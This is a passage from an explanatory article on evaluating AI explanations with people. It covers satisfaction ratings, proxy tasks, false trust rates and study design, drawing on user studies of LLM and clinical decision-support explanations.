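A good explanation should sometimes lower a user's trust. The epilepsy model described earlier relied on the weekday of the appointment, so a faithful explanation of its predictions should make a physician trust it less. The last statement on the satisfaction scale suits such cases better than a plain trust question, because users rate whether the explanation helps them judge when to trust the system and when not to. Their ratings still show only what they believe about their own judgement.

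The experts in Di Bonaventura and colleagues' study may likewise have been right to lose some trust, since they reported logical errors, vagueness and stereotypes in the explanations. An evaluator who counted every loss of trust as a failure would have penalised the system for being open to inspection.

### What a high score supports

Satisfaction is a reasonable goal because people are likely to stop reading explanations they dislike, and even a faithful explanation can't help someone who ignores it. Martens and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people are reluctant to use a model they don't understand, even when it would improve their decisions. They also point out that European data protection law requires information to be concise and in plain language. The studies described here collected ratings but didn't follow people over months of use, so they don't show how satisfaction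 affects reading habits. An evaluator could find out by recording how often users keep opening the explanations.

Users may also want something other than faithfulness. Of the 15 experts in Di Bonaventura and colleagues' study, 11 thought a good explanation should be coherent with human reasoning, and only 3 wanted it to be coherent with the model's. This preference makes sense for a moderator who needs to know why a slang term is offensive, but an explanation that follows human reasoning could hide the model's bias from someone checking for it.

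Satisfaction is most useful for choosing between explanations that have already passed tests of faithfulness and completeness. If two versions of the heart-disease explanation both name age, chest pain and the ST segment, the cardiologists' preference is a good reason to pick one. Their preference wouldn't justify keeping the version that names cholesterol instead of age.

A high score supports a claim about the people who gave it. For example, an evaluator could report that forty cardiologists who had used the system for a month rated its explanations 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for placebo explanations. If that difference is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can add that the content of the explanations contributed to the cardiologists' satisfaction. The scores do not show that patients would be satisfied or that the explanations are true. They also do not show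 that the cardiologists understood the model, since people can feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed, as *Measures for explainable AI* warns. To test their understanding, the evaluator would have to ask them questions with right and wrong answers, as Martens and colleagues did.

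## Testing what explanations do to people's decisions

A cardiologist can like an explanation, answer questions about it correctly and still accept the AI's wrong diagnosis because of it. An evaluator therefore has to record people's decisions to find out whether explanations improve them.

Higher ratings for explanations can even go with worse decisions. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people questions about short texts, along with answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. The people who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse. One automatic method of highlighting words got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw its highlights had the highest average score. However, the differences in performance between types of explanation were not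 statistically significant, and distrusting an AI helps when it is wrong half the time. The study therefore shows that satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring decisions, but not that it makes decisions worse.

### Three levels of evaluation

The three-level scheme that Nauta and colleagues summarise comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*:

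| Level | Participants | Task | In the heart-disease case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, often experts | The real task, or part of it | Cardiologists diagnose patients with the model's help |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's answer for another patient |
| Functionally grounded | None | A computed measure | Software checks the length of the explanation |

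For the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the AI's explanations with explanations people have written to help others do the same task. At the second level, participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to alter that output.

The third level relies on a stand-in for usefulness, such as brevity, and somebody has to have shown that the stand-in works.

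### When a simplified task misleads

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that show how much the task matters. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

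In the first experiment, a simulatability test, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
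| Correct when the AI erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

Results from the prediction task were wrong about which explanation people would prefer and did not reveal the difference in how well they caught errors. Preference was also misleading in the second experiment, where most people favoured the ingredient list even though it made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias.

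A likely reason for the reversal is that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but when making their own decision they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, probably because talking made them pay more attention. An evaluator who wants to observe normal behaviour should therefore not ask people to think aloud.

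Both experiments recruited ordinary online workers, so the difference came from the task rather than from expertise. Lay people can do a realistic task if it is one they actually face.

The second experiment also included two comparison groups. People who had no AI were right 46% of the time, and people who saw recommendations without explanations were right 68% of the time. Explanations raised this to 74%, but anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

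### The false trust rate

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. The false trust rate concerns the first:

$$\text{false trust rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that users accepted}}{\text{all answers that users accepted}}$$

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) used it to compare kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them physics, chemistry and maths problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument about these problems but usually not enough to solve them.

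Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions:

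- the answer alone
- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought
- the answer with a summary of that chain of thought
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, by a model instructed to argue that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and why it might not

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
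|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

For example, people with one-sided explanations accepted 74 of 100 right answers and 58 of 100 wrong ones. Their false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 58/132, or 43.9%.

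People rated the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but the two-sided ones had the lowest false trust rate. The one-sided explanations came from DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in reaching the answer, yet people rated DeepSeek-R1's own chain of thought lowest.

### How far the figures support the claims

In Palod and colleagues' table, the false trust rate was lower with each of the four types of explanation than with the answer alone. This contradicts their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, and their claim that only the two-sided explanation brought the rate below that baseline.

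The acceptance figures support their argument slightly better. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by about 14. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is what an informative explanation should do.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each condition had about 200 judgements, so the 95% margin of error on a difference in accuracy between two conditions is roughly 10 points. Accuracy ranged only from 53.8% to 60.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The false trust rate is less certain because it is based only on accepted answers, about 110 to 130 per condition. Its margin is about 13 points, and the largest gap in the table is 6.4. The true margins are probably wider, since each person made eight judgements and these are not independent.

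The advice to use two-sided explanations for unsure people also depends on how unsure they are. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, two-sided explanations had the lowest false trust rate, at 35.7%. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the chain of thought had a slightly lower rate (43.9%, against 45.9% for two-sided explanations). These subgroups are smaller than the full conditions, so neither result is firm. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger trial.

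A false trust rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as they did with the chain of thought. If half the answers are wrong, the false trust rate is 42%. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, people accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones. The rate then falls to 7%, even though people are no better at spotting errors. Rates from studies with different error rates are therefore not comparable.

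### Reliance on right and wrong answers

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations persuade people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 adults on factual questions with two possible answers. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong on four of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, not an account of how the model had reached it.

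The last column of the table follows from the first two.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Taken alone, the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could be due to chance, but adding explanations to answers with links produced a further rise of 8.7 points. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones even without an explanation, probably because the questions had surprising answers.

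Without links, explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but the false trust rate still fell from 54% to 51% because acceptance of right answers rose more. An evaluator who reported only that rate would miss the extra errors. It is better to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, as Kim and colleagues did, and calculate the false trust rate from them if a single figure is needed.

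Links worked better than explanations at reducing reliance on wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general. The links led to real and relevant pages, but an AI's sources are not always real or relevant.

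Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave population figures that work out to about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three explanations had such contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

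### Confidence and misread reasoning

People can also be too confident that an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. An evaluator can compare these estimates with how often the answers are actually correct. If people give an average estimate of 80% for answers that are right 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

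Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation began by expressing doubt when the model had assigned its answer a low probability. Participants then estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now very old, but the preference for length is a trait of readers and may well persist.

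Confidence would be less of a problem if people could follow how a model used its reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this, using chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. For each of 50 questions, 80 participants had to pick which of four sentences had changed the later sentence when removed.

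Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%, despite bonuses for high scores, and people who spent longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy on Qwen's texts was 20.9%, below chance, so readers apparently followed a plausible story that differed from what the model had done.

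Levy and colleagues measured what influences the next sentence, not what determines the final answer, and the models got every one of these problems right. In one example, removing the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed which remark came next. A reader could miss that influence and still understand the calculation. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that people who read a chain of thought can tell which parts the model relied on.

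### A study with clinicians

Studies of experts at their own work are rarer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight professional sleep scorers each marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in about twelve hours of recordings. They worked without AI, with an AI that only marked the arousals, or with a transparent version that also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it. The scorers had the AI's help either from the start or as a check after they had finished.

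Scorers with AI help did better than those without it, but they were judged by the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours the AI. When the help came as a final check, the transparent version improved the median score for detecting events by about 30% over the plain one, but it also took more time. Most participants preferred having help from the start, which was faster, although checking at the end gave better counts of arousals. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes.

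The explanations were charts, so the results may not carry over to prose. The transparent version also added several things at once, so the study can't show whether the confidence figures or the explanations helped more. Eight people are too few to represent the profession, but each made many decisions on a task they do for a living.

Kraft and colleagues also cite research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice and relied on it anyway. This suggests that asking experts how they use explanations can't replace observing them.

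### How to run such a study

1. **Choose a decision that users can't easily check for themselves.** In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of answers correctly without any explanation, so an explanation had little to add. Participants still need enough background to understand what they read.
2. **Include enough wrong answers.** A balance of right and wrong makes both kinds of mistake visible. If the AI were right 95% of the time, someone who saw eight cases would meet a wrong answer less than once on average.
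3. **Assign people at random to comparison groups.** One group should see the AI's answer without an explanation and another should see a placebo explanation of similar length. A group with no AI shows whether the system helps at all.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** Otherwise, participants may accept everything to finish sooner.
5. **Calculate the number of participants in advance**, and register the main measure and the analysis before collecting data.
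6. **Ask for opinions separately**, after each decision or at the end.

A study that uses a balanced set of answers could underestimate how often real users would accept an error, because real users of a good system see few errors and may be less watchful. The evaluator should keep the two acceptance rates separate and use the system's real error rate to estimate the false trust rate in practice, as in the calculation above.

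Neither Palod and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues had a placebo group, so the content of their explanations may account for only part of the effects.

The number of judgements *n* needed in each group depends on the difference the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true acceptance rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

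$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 46.9% with a two-sided one. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group, or 183 people if each judges four wrong answers. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, it takes about 240 people, nearly ten times the 25 the study had in each condition. Kim and colleagues set their target of 300 participants after a similar calculation on pilot data. They also showed every participant all the versions, which reduces the number of people needed, though seeing one version may affect how someone treats the next.

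For the heart-disease model, an evaluator could choose past cases in which later tests established the diagnosis, half of which the model got wrong. Cardiologists would see the model's answer alone, with the original explanation, with a version that names age, or with a placebo explanation. If the model gives too much weight to age, the version that names age might help them reject its wrong diagnoses in older patients. The evaluator should also count the right diagnoses they reject, in case the explanation makes them suspicious of every older patient's result. The cardiologists should have the same options as in the clinic. Kraft and colleagues point to research in which allowing for real choices, such as referring a case to a senior colleague, could change how an explanation is judged.

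### How often researchers test decisions

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explanation method with people.

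That figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms did not include "user study", probably the most common name for such work, and a paper can report a test with people without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues note that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is higher partly because they covered only papers introducing an explanation method, while Suh and colleagues covered explainable AI much more broadly. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which about 5% of evaluations studied real users doing real tasks.

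Many of the existing studies are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not state how many people took part. Others only asked participants whether they found a system explainable, or compared the system with an obviously worse alternative.

Healthcare studies tend to be small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies published up to May 2024. The average number of participants was 34.5, and 21 of the quantitative studies, about half, had 16 or fewer. Nearly all the studies recruited people with medical training, but only three looked at how people with a health condition dealt with explanations about it. The review included only studies that tested explanations with users, so it can't show how common such tests are.

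### When a cheaper test is enough

Studies with experts are slow and expensive, but studies with lay people are much less so. Kim and colleagues paid 320 participants $3.75 each, or $1,200 in total, and the typical session lasted 15 minutes. Palod and colleagues can't have paid their participants more than $625 in total. Designing the study, getting ethical approval and analysing the results cost more than these payments, but the sums are small compared with the cost of deploying a system in a hospital or a bank.

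Tests of faithfulness and completeness don't require participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept tests without people when a method is still immature, when an experiment would be unethical, or when earlier studies have shown that a type of explanation works for people. The last condition is easy to apply too broadly, because a result for lay people with plenty of time may not hold for a doctor at the bedside. Replacing participants with language models can't confirm that it does.

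Cheaper tests are also the right way to decide which explanations deserve a larger study. An evaluator can first reject explanations that misstate the measured effects, then try the rest on lay people with a decision they can understand, and only then ask for experts' time. A final claim that explanations help cardiologists catch the model's mistakes has to be tested with cardiologists. A small group of them could not establish a difference of seven percentage points, but it could reveal a practical problem, such as doctors having no time to read the explanation during a clinic.
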